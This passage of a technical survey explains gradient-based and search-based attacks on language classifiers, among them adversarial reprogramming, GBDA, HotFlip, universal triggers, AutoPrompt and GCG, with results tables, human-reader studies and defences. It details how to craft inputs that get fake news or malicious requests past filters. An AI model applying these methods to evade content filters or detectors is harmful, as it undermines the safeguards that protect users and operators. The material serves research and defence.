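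$$\inf_g\Big\{\big[E_{\text{any}}(g)-E^*\big]+\big[E_{\text{allowed}}(g)-E_{\text{any}}(g)\big]\Big\},$$

where "inf" means the lowest value over all programs. The first bracket is lost information. It is positive when the victim gives the same label to inputs that need different answers. The second is the cost of a restricted label map, which can't make use of distinctions that the victim's labels preserve. $E_{\text{any}}(g)$ cancels, so the formula is mere bookkeeping, but the brackets call for different repairs.

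The two-label classifier of film reviews returns at most one bit of information per query, and less if one label is more common. That can be enough to sort tweets by sentiment, but telling apart five equally common surname languages takes about 2.3 bits. With only two possible labels, the attacker can classify at most 40 per cent of the surnames correctly. The attacker could get eight possible combinations of labels by sending each surname through three different programs, but this would triple the number of queries, and Neekhara and colleagues' attack uses only one program.

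A restricted label map can cause errors even when the victim model has enough labels. Suppose the question classifier labels 60 per cent of positive tweets "human" and the other 40 per cent "location", and labels all negative tweets "entity". These labels separate the two kinds of tweet perfectly, but a one-to-one map can let only one label stand for positive. If that label is "human", the tweets labelled "location" count as errors. If half of all tweets are positive, the map alone causes an error rate of 20 per cent.

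Even an attacker who sees only labels could fix this without further queries, if they had recorded the label the victim gave each training example. For each label, the attacker finds the most common correct answer among the examples that received it, and maps the label to that answer. This cannot lower accuracy on those examples and may raise it. In the surname experiment, it might also have assigned a language to the label "numeric", which had none.

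Ye and colleagues tested the split on two small networks, one fully connected and one convolutional, that recognised upright MNIST digits and returned only the predicted digit. The new task was to say whether a digit turned by 90 degrees was odd or even. The program either left the images unchanged or applied the same one of four rotations to all of them. The label map could either label each digit odd or even separately, or use only a single threshold between low and high digits. The table gives error rates on new images, in per cent.

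| Program | Label map | Fully connected, 50 examples | Fully connected, 3,200 examples | Convolutional, 3,200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rotation | Threshold | 47.0 | 43.9 | 39.6 |
| No rotation | Free | 44.2 | 39.8 | 35.4 |
| Four rotations | Threshold | 39.7 | 36.1 | 33.5 |
| Four rotations | Free | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Only the combination of rotations and a free map worked, and 50 examples were enough. In the other rows, 64 times as much data lowered the error by only a few points. The last row also shows that a weak guarantee is a poor predictor of the actual error. With four rotations and 1,024 label maps, the bound for 50 examples is about 4.7, but the error rate was 1 per cent.

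This is an easy case, because the victim already recognises digits and the program only has to turn them upright. When Ye and colleagues replaced the victims with untrained networks, the error rates were 43.6 and 50.8 per cent, close to guessing. They conclude that the attacker's parts help only if the victim already makes the distinctions the new task needs. But choosing among four rotations gives the attacker almost no influence over the victim, whereas a program with thousands of adjustable numbers can do far more with a random network.

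### Networks with random weights

*Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* contains a proof that random networks can be reprogrammed. It concerns networks with one hidden layer of $k$ units:

$$N(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}a_j\max(w_j\cdot x,\,0)$$

The weights $w_j$ and $a_j$ are random, and the sign of $N(x)$ is the label. In the new task, the two classes are opposite black-and-white patterns, $\varphi$ and $-\varphi$. Each input is a noisy copy of one of them, in which every pixel has flipped with a probability slightly below one half.

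Each hidden unit is active for one of the two patterns and inactive for the other. A unit is helpful if its output weight $a_j$ pushes the answer towards the pattern that activates it, and unhelpful if it pushes the answer towards the other pattern. The attacker adds a program $p$ to every input, which shifts the value inside unit $j$ by $w_j\cdot p$. The attacker wants this shift to be zero for helpful units and large and negative for unhelpful ones, which turns them off. With $k$ hidden units and $d$ input values, this gives $k$ linear equations for the $d$ numbers in $p$, which almost certainly have a solution if $k\le d$.

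With the unhelpful units silenced, the remaining ones mostly push the output towards the right class. Expected accuracy approaches 100 per cent as $d$ grows, provided the patterns are not too large in scale or too noisy for the width of the network. The network contributes only random units for the program to select from, without any learned knowledge. The proof shows that a suitable program exists but does not show that gradient descent finds it.

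The paper also proves that training can make reprogramming fail. Suppose two training inputs have a positive inner product exactly when they belong to the same class. If training on such data continues indefinitely in tiny steps, every hidden unit either shrinks to zero or ends up pointing in one of two directions, one for each class, so the attacker no longer has a variety of units to choose from. If the new task's pattern points the wrong way for the chosen label map, no program does much better than guessing.

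The paper's formula limits accuracy to about 51 per cent when, for example, there are 784 inputs, the flip probability is 0.4 and the angle between $\varphi$ and the direction the network uses to separate its classes is 120 degrees. An attacker who sees the new task before fixing the label map could swap the two labels, and the limit would no longer apply. With many classes, correcting the map might be harder.

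This resembles Zheng and colleagues' suggestion that a network trained on simple data learns too simple a function. But it does not explain their failed digit networks, since those had many layers and ten classes and trained for only ten epochs. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* leaves it to future experiments to check whether long training causes such failures in practice.

The paper's own experiments use untrained image networks and follow up the earlier suspicion that poorly scaled random weights make such networks hard to reprogram. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through them using averages recorded during training. An untrained network has no recorded averages, so with the default settings it behaves as if these layers were missing. The researchers therefore sent 50 images of random noise through each network to record the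 averages, then froze everything.

After this rescaling, programs for MNIST reached 88.8 to 91.8 per cent accuracy on five untrained networks and 72.0 per cent on the sixth, ResNet-152V2. Zheng and colleagues' untrained EfficientNet had reached 11.8 per cent. The rescaling does not explain all of the improvement, because these programs also blended the digit with a trainable picture instead of using a frame. The digit was enlarged to full size and blended in at about 5 per cent strength. Blending generally worked better than a frame in the same experiments.

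These results make it more plausible that poor scaling also limited how well some of the untrained text classifiers could be reprogrammed. A similar correction would be to rescale an untrained text classifier's weights until different inputs produce clearly different scores, then train the program again. However, MNIST is an easy task, since a plain linear classifier trained on the pixels also gets roughly 92 per cent right.

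### Learning to use all the scores

A fixed label map looks only at the labels assigned to the new classes and ignores the rest of the victim's output. *You Only Reprogram Once* reports how much accuracy this costs for image classifiers that return all 1,000 of their scores. The method, YORO, sends each training image through the victim once, without training the input. It records the average list of scores, $\mu_c$, for each new class $c$, the share $\pi_c$ of examples in that class, and a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how scores vary within classes. A new image with scores $z$ then goes to the class with the highest value of

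$$z^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c-\tfrac12\,\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c+\ln\pi_c.$$

This is linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s. It gives more weight to a difference between two classes if the scores vary little in that direction within each class. With 1,000 scores and few images, the estimate of $\Sigma$ is unreliable, so YORO blends it with a simpler matrix that treats all scores as independent and equally variable.

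The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy in per cent, both averaged over twelve datasets and on one of them, the SVHN house numbers. The program here is a trainable pattern laid over the whole image. The competing methods trained this pattern for 200 epochs.

| Label map | Training of the input | Average | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, updated during training | 200 epochs | 43.2 | 78.3 |
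| Probabilities from the victim's top scores | 200 epochs | 50.7 | 78.8 |
| Trained linear layer on all scores | 200 epochs | 60.8 | 83.7 |
| YORO | None | 69.1 | 60.6 |
| YORO | 20 epochs | 71.9 | 84.7 |

On average, a better label map improved results more than training the input for 200 epochs did. The trained linear layer and YORO's map both compute a weighted sum of all the scores plus a constant for each class, so YORO's lead over the linear layer comes from how the weights were fitted. With a frame around the image, that lead was larger, 68.6 against 56.3 per cent, but the comparison is less fair because YORO enlarged the small images and the older methods did not.

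House numbers are the clearest exception. Without input training, YORO scored 23 points below the linear layer, but after 20 epochs of training it scored higher. A network trained on photographs of objects seems to give similar scores to different digits, so some of the information is lost before any label map can use it, and changing the input can recover it. Traffic signs showed the same pattern less strongly, with YORO's score rising from 75.9 to 84.5 per cent.

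An attacker gains less from this when the target is a text classifier. The question classifier outputs six scores instead of 1,000, and the black-box attacker in Neekhara and colleagues' work sees none of them. The program also has to turn a surname into a sequence of English words before the classifier can score it. If an untrained program maps the surname to arbitrary words, the scores may carry little information about the surname's language, and the attacker would still have to train the program.

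## Writing adversarial text by optimising token probabilities

Attackers can also optimise token probabilities to make a classifier fail at its original task. They start from a text that the classifier labels correctly and replace a few tokens so that the classifier's label changes but a person's would not. Unlike the inputs used for reprogramming, which can be nonsense, the altered text has to make sense to readers. For example, someone who wants to get fake news past a filter needs people to understand and believe it.

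### Learning where to replace and what to insert

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, split the task into choosing which $k$ positions to change and choosing what to put there. Greedy Attack does both by querying the victim model. It blanks out each word in turn, picks the $k$ positions where this changes the model's prediction most, and tries every word from a short list at each of them. For film reviews, the list held the 500 most frequent words. The average review has 326 words, so replacing two of them takes about 326 + 2 × 500 = 1,326 queries.

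Gumbel Attack trains one network to give each position in a text a probability of being changed, and another to give each candidate word a probability of being used at each position. During training, the attack draws both positions and replacement words as Gumbel-Softmax samples, so gradients can flow from the victim classifier back to the two networks. To choose several positions at once, it draws $k$ relaxed samples and keeps the largest weight at each position. Like an adversarial program, the trained networks can alter any number of new texts without further calls to the victim.

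Greedy Attack was more effective than Gumbel Attack. A character-based convolutional network sorted news articles into four topics with 90.09 per cent accuracy, but did no better than guessing after Greedy Attack changed five characters per article. On a word-based classifier of film reviews, replacing two words lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points with Greedy Attack and 25 with Gumbel Attack, where accuracy means agreement with the classifier's predictions on the unaltered texts. Gumbel Attack was the fastest of the methods compared, even including its training time. Its texts also remained about as effective against classifiers with a different design, while Greedy Attack's texts lost some of their effect on film reviews.

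Both methods choose replacements only for their effect on the victim model. In one review, Greedy Attack turned a "wonderfully crafted film" into a "4 crafted film", and in others it inserted "worst" where the word made no sense. Yang and colleagues showed crowd workers 200 reviews for which both attacks had flipped the model's prediction. The workers' accuracy fell by 10.5 points for Greedy Attack and 7.5 for Gumbel Attack. Most readers could still tell whether the reviewer liked the film, although they would probably have noticed something wrong with the text.

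Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, trained a network to generate adversarial reviews from scratch. The attacker chooses a sentiment, and the network generates a review that should convey that sentiment to a person but get the opposite label from the victim classifier. Gumbel-Softmax connects the network's word choices to the victim during training. A separate network for each sentiment compares the output with real reviews, which discourages the generating network from producing a review of the opposite sentiment.

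### A matrix of scores for a single text

Guo and colleagues' Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA) trains a matrix of scores $\Theta$, with one row for each of the text's $n$ positions and one column for each of the $V$ tokens in the victim's vocabulary. The softmax of row $i$ gives the token probabilities $\pi_i$ for that position, and Gumbel-Softmax carries the victim's gradient back to the scores. Because the attacker trains the scores directly, the optimisation has to start again for every text, whereas the program that produces the scores in vocabulary remapping also works on new inputs.

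The attack has to begin near the original text. Guo and colleagues set every score to zero except those of the original tokens, which start at a constant $C$ of 12 or 15. The initial probability of drawing the original token at a given position is then

$$\frac{e^C}{e^C+V-1}.$$

BERT, a widely used language model that Google released in 2018, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. The table shows how different starting scores affect a text of 50 tokens. The first row uses the scores from Wang and colleagues' earlier attack on translation models, which started the original token at 1 and all others at −1.

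| Starting scores | Probability of keeping a token | Expected changes in 50 tokens | Chance of an unchanged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 0.0002 | 50 | 0% |
| 12 and 0 | 0.84 | 7.9 | 0.02% |
| 15 and 0 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 63% |

With scores of 1 and −1, the original token is the most likely one at every position, but the other 30,521 tokens together have nearly all the probability, so the first draws would be random words. A much larger $C$ would make the original tokens hard to replace, because the other tokens would have almost no weight in the mixture and so get almost no gradient.

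Guo and colleagues update $\Theta$ with Adam for 100 steps, using a learning rate of 0.3 and ten noisy samples per step. Adam divides each score's step by the usual size of its gradient, which partly makes up for small gradients and limits the score's movement to roughly 0.3 per step. If the original token's score falls and a replacement's rises at that rate, the gap shrinks by 0.6 per step, so a replacement needs about 20 steps to close a gap of 12 and 25 to close a gap of 15. The 100 steps are enough to change any token, but the starting values give the original text a considerable advantage.

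### The three terms of the loss

The attack minimises the sum of three terms, averaged over the noisy samples:

$$\mathcal L(\Theta)=\mathbb E\Big[\ell_{\text{margin}}+\lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\text{NLL}+\lambda_{\text{sim}}\,(1-R)\Big]$$

The margin loss rewards a wrong label. If $\phi_y$ is the victim's logit for the correct class $y$, then

$$\ell_{\text{margin}}=\max\Big(\phi_y-\max_{c\neq y}\phi_c+\kappa,\;0\Big).$$

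Suppose the correct class has a logit of 6, the runner-up has 2, and $\kappa$ is 5. The loss is then 9. It reaches zero when a wrong class's logit exceeds the correct class's by 5, and from then on only the other two terms affect the scores. Guo and colleagues choose $\kappa$ from 3, 5 and 10. A clear lead is useful because switching from mixtures to real tokens may reduce the margin.

The second term, the negative log-likelihood, measures how unlikely the text is according to a language model that predicts each token from the ones before it. For a mixture, the attack takes a weighted average over the candidate tokens. If "camel" has a weight of 0.7 and "animal" 0.3, and the language model gives them probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01, the term for this position is 0.7 × 6.9 + 0.3 × 4.6, or about 6.2. Shifting weight to "animal", the more likely word, lowers the term. The language model has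 to divide text into the same tokens as the victim, since both receive the same mixtures. For BERT, Guo and colleagues trained one on Wikipedia text.

The third term keeps the new text close to the original, using a measure called BERTScore. A language model first turns each token into a vector that depends on its context. For each original token, with vector $v_i$, the measure finds the most similar vector $v'_j$ in the altered text:

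$$R=\sum_i w_i\max_j\, v_i\cdot v'_j$$

The weights $w_i$ sum to 1 and are larger for rare words. If three tokens have weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and best matches of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6, then $R$ is 0.77 and the penalty is 0.23. Guo and colleagues choose $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ between 20 and 200, so this penalty adds between 4.6 and 46 to the loss. At the upper end, it is much larger than the margin loss in the example above.

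All three terms are differentiable with respect to the mixtures, so one backward pass computes all their gradients. An attack that swaps words by trial and error can only check fluency and similarity for the candidates it tries. But GBDA only penalises poor fluency and low similarity, so a large enough improvement in the margin loss can outweigh the penalty for an odd or misleading word.

After the 100 steps, the attacker samples texts from the final probabilities until the victim model misclassifies one, trying up to 100 texts when the model's weights are known. The attacker could also reject texts that look unnatural, though Guo and colleagues did not.

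### Results on BERT and other models

Guo and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts from each dataset. BERT's accuracy fell from 95.1 to 2.5 per cent on AG News, a set of news articles in four categories, and from 93.0 to 3.0 per cent on film reviews. They had also trained GPT-2, a text generator from OpenAI, to classify news, and its accuracy fell from 94.8 to 6.6 per cent. These were strong results in 2021, but the models are now old and small.

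The printed examples show the effect of the fluency term. One article reports that the European Commission will approve accession talks with Turkey, and GPT-2 correctly classified it as world news. With the fluency term, GBDA changed "European Commission" to "eurozone Union" and "talks with Turkey" to "talks with Barcelona", and GPT-2 classified the result as business with a probability of about 100 per cent. Without the term, the attack produced fragments such as "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations".

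A fluency term doesn't guarantee readable text. *GhostPrompt* (Zeng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of score matrix, with coherence and similarity terms, against models that process images and text, but one of its printed prompts still contains "Jerusalem fonts center image download help".

### Attacking a model through another model

Many different texts can be sampled from the final probabilities, which helps when attacking a model whose weights are unknown. Guo and colleagues optimised $\Theta$ on GPT-2, sampled up to 1,000 texts for each original, and sent them to BERT one by one until it gave a wrong label. This attack used only BERT's labels. The table compares it with three attacks that search for replacements by querying BERT directly and need its scores. Accuracy is measured on BERT after the attack, and similarity is the cosine similarity between sentence vectors of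 the original and altered texts, with a maximum of 1.

| Attack | AG News: accuracy | Queries | Similarity | Film reviews: accuracy | Queries | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA, via GPT-2 | 8.8% | 107 | 0.69 | 8.5% | 116 | 0.92 |
| BERT-Attack | 10.6% | 213 | 0.63 | 11.4% | 454 | 0.86 |
| BAE | 13.0% | 419 | 0.75 | 24.0% | 592 | 0.95 |
| TextFooler | 12.6% | 357 | 0.57 | 13.6% | 1,134 | 0.86 |

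On AG News, the lead over BERT-Attack is 1.8 points. With 1,000 texts, the standard error of such a difference is about 1.3 points, so the lead may be due to chance. The saving in queries is more convincing. The query count excludes the computation on GPT-2, but the owner of the victim model can't see that computation.

However, the attacker needs a local model that performs the same task. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the same datasets as the victim, but an attacker facing a company's private spam filter would first have to collect similar labelled messages. Attacking through a local model also makes the texts less similar to the originals. On AG News, GBDA's texts had a similarity of 0.82 when it attacked BERT directly and 0.69 when it used GPT-2. Guo and colleagues found that a smaller $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ gives more aggressive changes that transfer better.

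Transfer is probably easier here than in reprogramming, because an altered news article is still close to the texts on which both models trained.

### From tokens to text and back

An attacker who submits text has to convert the chosen tokens to ordinary characters. The victim's software then splits those characters into tokens again, and these aren't always the tokens the attacker optimised. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the tokens "jui" and "cy" form "juicy", which the software splits into "juic" and "y".

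This affected about 2 per cent of tokens, or one in a text of 50, and had little effect on success. All the accuracies above are for texts that had gone through this conversion. An attacker can also keep sampling texts until one is unchanged by it. The problem doesn't arise for victim models whose tokens are whole words separated by spaces, such as the question classifier, because joining and splitting the words returns the same list.

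GBDA also can't insert or delete tokens, only replace them, so it can't turn one word into two or rearrange a sentence. For a 50-token text, it optimises about 1.5 million scores with BERT, far more than it needs, since most successful attacks change only a few tokens. Each text takes about 20 seconds, roughly as long as with BERT-Attack, because every step involves forward and backward passes through the victim model and the models that measure fluency and similarity. Attacking 1,000 texts one after another would take more than five hours.

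### High similarity, different meaning

The attack counts as a success when the victim model's label changes, but the change is evidence of a mistake only if the correct label has stayed the same. Some of the examples that Guo and colleagues print may not meet this condition. Several come from MNLI, a dataset in which the model judges whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. In one pair, the first sentence has a man thinking "in circles of worry", and the second puts him in "loops of worry". GBDA changed the second "worry" to "hell", and the model's answer changed from "follows" to "neutral". "Neutral" is a reasonable answer, because being worried doesn't clearly imply being in hell.

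In a clearer example, the first sentence says that pesticide levels should not exceed official values where these are available, and the second contradicts it by saying that there is "no assigned value" for the maximum. GBDA replaced "no" with "varying", which removed the contradiction, and the model correctly stopped classifying the pair as a contradiction.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a small edit, such as inserting "not", can reverse a sentence's meaning. Their main evidence that the attacks preserve meaning is the similarity score, which stays above 0.8 in most of their direct attacks. But a score averaged over a whole text can stay high when one decisive word changes. For example, replacing "Turkey" with "Barcelona" in a 40-word article leaves the other 39 words unchanged.

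Similarity scores are also weak evidence for web requests, because a changed request may stop working, in which case a detector that passes it hasn't let an attack through. *WADBERT* (2026) tests a detector of malicious requests against several word-level attacks. Texts altered by BERT-Attack had similarity scores of 0.92 and 0.97, but the paper warns that such scores don't guarantee that a request still has valid syntax or carries out its attack.

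### What human readers notice

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran the largest study of how people judge such texts, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* They asked 378 people about texts from nine word-level attacks on classifiers of film and service reviews. The attacks included GBDA's three competitors above, but not GBDA itself. Among other things, participants had to say whether each review was positive or negative. The table shows how often they gave the original label.

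| Attack | How it searches | Original label |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | Suggestions from a masked language model | 55.4% |
| CLARE | Suggestions from a masked language model | 55.4% |
| BERT-Attack | Suggestions from a masked language model | 71.1% |
| PSO | Evolutionary search | 63.5% |
| FGA | Evolutionary search | 84.2% |
| IGA | Evolutionary search | 87.5% |
| PWWS | Greedy search | 74.8% |
| TextFooler | Greedy search | 85.9% |
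| Kuleshov | Greedy search | 86.8% |
| Unaltered texts | None | 88.8% |

Overall, participants gave 28 per cent of the altered texts a label different from the original. They did the same for 11 per cent of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points. With BAE and CLARE, participants did little better than guessing between the two labels. Both attacks use a masked language model to suggest words that fit the surrounding text, and "terrible" fits "the acting was ..." just as well as "wonderful" does.

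These results contradict the similarity scores. In Guo and colleagues' comparison on film reviews, BAE had the highest similarity, 0.95, and TextFooler had 0.86. In the reader study, however, people recovered the original label for 85.9 per cent of TextFooler's texts and only 55.4 per cent of BAE's. The two studies used different victim models and only partly the same data, but the difference is too large to ignore. GBDA's score of 0.92 on film reviews is therefore weak evidence of how readers would label its texts. Its fluency term also favours words that fit the context, although its similarity term constrains the choice among them.

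Participants identified 60 per cent of the altered texts as computer-altered. Detection may be harder in long documents. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of attacks on language models that review scientific papers, people with experience in academic writing were asked to find the altered paragraph. Synonym substitutions were particularly hard to find, even for readers who knew the paper had been altered.

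*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that replaces or deletes words using suggestions from a masked language model, working on several partly altered texts at once. On a fact-checking task, the attack changed an adversarially trained classifier's prediction every time, and the altered texts scored 0.84 out of 1 on an automatic measure of how well they kept their meaning. But when human judges examined a sample of altered texts from this task, nearly all of them aimed at that classifier, they found that 7 per cent kept the original meaning, 63 per cent changed it and 30 per cent were nonsense. In fact-checking, a claim with a different meaning may have a different correct label, so most of these successes don't show that the classifier made a mistake.

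An attack can also lower accuracy further just by changing more words. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, evolve a population of altered texts by combining and mutating lists of replacements. In their best case, they reduced a classifier's accuracy from 76.8 to 5.8 per cent, while BAE reduced it to 27.6. But their method changed nearly twice as many words. Each replacement also only has to suit the neighbouring words, not the word it replaces, a weakness that BAE's texts also showed with human readers.

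### GBDA when only paraphrases count

*SPARTA*, by Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025), tests GBDA under stricter rules. The attacks target models that take a picture and a question, such as what a girl might use to eat her dessert, and mark the matching area. An attack succeeds if it reduces the marked area's overlap with the correct area by at least 5 per cent and the altered question is still a valid paraphrase. A language model judges validity, with extra checks on similarity, capital letters and final punctuation.

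GBDA succeeded on 2.1 to 18.7 per cent of questions, depending on the model and dataset. Asking a language model to paraphrase the question succeeded on 20.9 to 32.9 per cent, and beat GBDA in all twelve comparisons. The paper's own method succeeded on 28.2 to 53.2 per cent. It uses a network that converts sentences into vectors and back, and searches among those vectors, so it can rephrase a whole question instead of replacing tokens one for one.

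The task is quite different from text classification, and short questions leave few words to replace, so these figures don't carry over directly to news articles. On 310 pairs labelled by humans, about a third of the paraphrases the automatic judge accepted were invalid, and it rejected about 15 per cent of the valid ones. Still, the results suggest that much of GBDA's success depends on being allowed to change the meaning.

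### Defences

Spelling correction is a natural first defence against character changes. One article that fooled the character-based network contained "aiplications" for "applications", which a spell-checker would fix. Dyrmishi and colleagues left character-level attacks out of their study because people notice them easily and software can often reverse them.

A provider could use the same kind of language-model filter against word changes as against reprogramming. Such filters usually measure perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token. *TextGrad* (2022) reports perplexities for several attacks on BERT. On short film-review sentences, GBDA succeeded on 85.7 per cent of texts. Its average perplexity was 314, compared with 431 for TextFooler and 266 for the paper's own gradient-based method. On another dataset, GBDA's perplexity was 1,473, nearly five times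 that of the paper's method, so GBDA's texts would be much easier to filter out.

With a strict threshold, a filter like this would reject some legitimate users, because honest text with typing errors or unusual names can also have a high perplexity. An attacker who knows about the filter can raise $\lambda_{\text{lm}}$, or draw more texts and submit only those that pass. This would probably lower the attack's success rate, by an amount that depends on the threshold and the task.

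Adversarial training makes attacks harder but doesn't stop them. Fazla and colleagues tested attacks on five misinformation tasks, and on four of them BERT-Attack fooled an adversarially trained RoBERTa less often than it fooled an ordinary BERT. On propaganda detection, its success rate fell from 70 to 32 per cent. Part of the difference may come from RoBERTa being a better model. BeamAttack still succeeded 97 per cent of the time on propaganda detection, about as often as against BERT, but an automatic score of how well the altered text kept its meaning fell from 0.77 to 0.55. This is a gain for the defender, because the attacker had to damage the text more.

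In a certified defence, the defender lists the permitted replacements for each word and tries to prove that no combination of them changes the label. Suppose a simple classifier adds up a score for each word and calls a review positive if the total is above zero. In one review, "good" scores 2 and its listed synonyms at least 0.8, "fun" scores 1 and its listed synonyms at least 0.6, and the remaining words add −0.5 and have no listed synonyms. The total can't fall below 0.8 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.9, so the review stays positive whichever listed synonyms the attacker picks.

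This calculation avoids testing every combination, of which there are about 95 trillion for 20 words with five options each. For a neural network, the defender has to carry such bounds through every layer. The bounds usually become looser from layer to layer, so the proof can fail even for a text whose classification no attacker could change.

*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026) develop defences of this kind, which limit how much a network's output can grow when its input changes. They also test their classifiers against actual attacks, including evolutionary ones. *S-GBT* measures accuracy under attack only on texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. A model that classifies 80 per cent of texts correctly and withstands the attack on 90 per cent of those would score 90 per cent, although it classifies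 only 72 per cent of all texts correctly under attack.

The guarantee covers only the listed replacements. GBDA can put any token in any position, so it can replace "Turkey" with "Barcelona", which no list of synonyms would include. A defender could not sensibly add all such replacements to the list, because if none of them changed a classifier's output, that output would not depend on what the text is about.

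## Token swaps, projection and random search compared with relaxation

GBDA trains token probabilities and draws most of its real tokens only at the end. Other methods keep a text of real tokens throughout and change it step by step. They measure every loss on a text the attacker could send, so they need no final conversion that could undo the result. The hard part is choosing the next change, because even a short text has thousands of neighbours that differ in one token.

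### Estimating every swap from one gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, avoid testing the neighbours one by one. They run the classifier forward and backward once, which gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at each position. The estimated effect of replacing token $a$ with token $b$ is then

$$\Delta L\approx\big(e(b)-e(a)\big)\cdot\nabla_e L,$$

where $e(a)$ and $e(b)$ are the two embeddings. The formula takes the slope at the current token and extends it in a straight line to the new one. It needs only one multiplication of vectors per swap, so the attacker can score every token at every position and make the swap with the best score.

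The estimate fails where the loss is curved. In the earlier example with embeddings of −1 and +1 and a loss of $e^2$, HotFlip predicts a change of −4 for a swap in either direction, but the true change is 0. An attacker who relied on these estimates without measuring the loss would swap the two tokens back and forth forever.

HotFlip still worked well on its first target, a network that sorted news articles into four topics and took single characters as tokens. Changing the "d" in "mood" to "P" switched the label of an article about Soweto from world news to science and technology. By changing at most 10 per cent of the characters, the attack fooled the classifier on more than 90 per cent of articles, even when Ebrahimi and colleagues required a confidence of 0.9 in the wrong label. They used beam search, which keeps several partly altered texts and makes further changes to the best ones.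 With $b$ texts and $r$ changes, it takes about $br$ forward and backward passes. Measuring the loss of every possible change would multiply the number of forward passes by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet.

The attack was also fast enough to use for adversarial training, which lowered its success rate from 98.2 to 69.3 per cent. Training on noisy embeddings lowered it only to 87.4 per cent. For this classifier, at least, training on real character changes worked better than training on vectors that match no character.

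The method succeeded much less often at word level. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements with similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and excluded common function words. Under these rules, one or two swaps fooled a film-review classifier on 41 sentences, or 2 per cent of those it had classified correctly. The rules probably explain most of the drop, since they leave few words to choose from.

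### Listing candidates, then testing them

A simple repair is to treat the gradient's scores as a shortlist. Suppose the loss is still $e^2$, the current token is at −1, and the vocabulary has four other tokens:

| Embedding of the new token | Predicted change in loss | True change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −8 | +8 |
| 1 | −4 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −2.4 | −0.96 |
| −0.5 | −1 | −0.75 |

HotFlip would choose the token at 3, the worst of the four. An attacker who runs the model on the top two candidates learns that neither helps, and one who tests the top three finds the best choice, the token at 0.2.

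Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, search this way for a few words that cause the same wrong answer when added to any input. They start with "the the the", average the gradient over a batch of inputs, and use it to list the 20 best-scoring words for each position. They then test these words on the batch, one position at a time from left to right, and keep the word with the lowest loss at each. One round for three words takes 60 tests, whereas testing every word in the question classifier's vocabulary at each position would take more than 3,600.

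Wallace and colleagues found that testing more candidates greatly improved their attack on a film-review classifier, while beam search added little or nothing for classification. They also tried projected gradient descent, which adjusts the embeddings and then maps them back to real tokens, but it converged more slowly.

For film reviews, the search excluded words that express an opinion. It returned "zoning tapping fiennes", and putting these words in front of positive reviews cut accuracy from 86.2 to 29.1 per cent. For pairs of sentences, adding the single word "nobody" made one model classify 99.43 per cent of the pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first as contradictions. "Nobody" is strongly associated with contradictions in that dataset, so the search had found a shortcut that the model learned in training.

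A trigger like this forces one answer. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, use nearly the same search to get correct answers to a new task. Their victim is a language model trained to fill in missing words. The prompt consists of the input, a few trigger tokens that are the same for every input, and a gap to fill. This is the text counterpart of the frame around a digit, but made of real tokens. The search repeats these steps:

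1. Take a batch of training examples, put each into the prompt with the current trigger tokens, and compute the probability of the correct label.
2. Backpropagate to the embedding of one trigger token.
3. Multiply this gradient by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, and list the $k$ tokens with the best scores.
4. Put each candidate into the prompt and measure the true probability of the correct labels on a separate batch.
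5. Keep the best token, and check the new prompt on held-out data.

At the end, the attacker takes the prompt that did best on the held-out data. Steps 1 to 3 require about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass, and step 4 requires $k$ forward passes. Shin and colleagues set $k$ to 10 or 100 for film reviews. At 100, nearly all the computation goes into testing candidates.

The label map comes from the data too. Each label has several words, and its probability is the sum of the model's probabilities for those words. Shin and colleagues first train a linear classifier on the model's vectors at the gap, then choose the words whose output vectors the classifier scores highest for each label. The words for a positive review include "marvelous" but also "Cris".

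The table gives accuracy on film-review sentences, in per cent. The hand-written prompt continued each sentence with "this movie was".

| Model | Hand-written prompt | AutoPrompt | All weights retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.2 | 82.3 | 93.5 |
| RoBERTa | 85.2 | 91.4 | 96.7 |

RoBERTa's best prompt was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which nobody would have written by hand. Trying all the settings took two days on eight GPUs. Hambardzumyan and colleagues got better results on the same sentences with free vectors than these prompts did.

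AutoPrompt tests replacements for one position at a time. A later method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), draws a random batch from the best-scoring replacements at all positions, tests them and keeps the best. This lets the search work first on whichever position offers the largest improvement. Akar's search for suffixes that make a chatbot answer in German has the same form.

### Updating a continuous copy

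Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, return to gradient descent on vectors but take every gradient at real tokens. Their method, PEZ, stores a list of free vectors $P$. In each step it finds the nearest real token to each vector, which gives a text $P'$, runs the model on $P'$, and applies the resulting gradient to $P$:

$$P\leftarrow P-\gamma\,\nabla_{P'}L(P'),$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size. The final answer is the list of tokens nearest to $P$.

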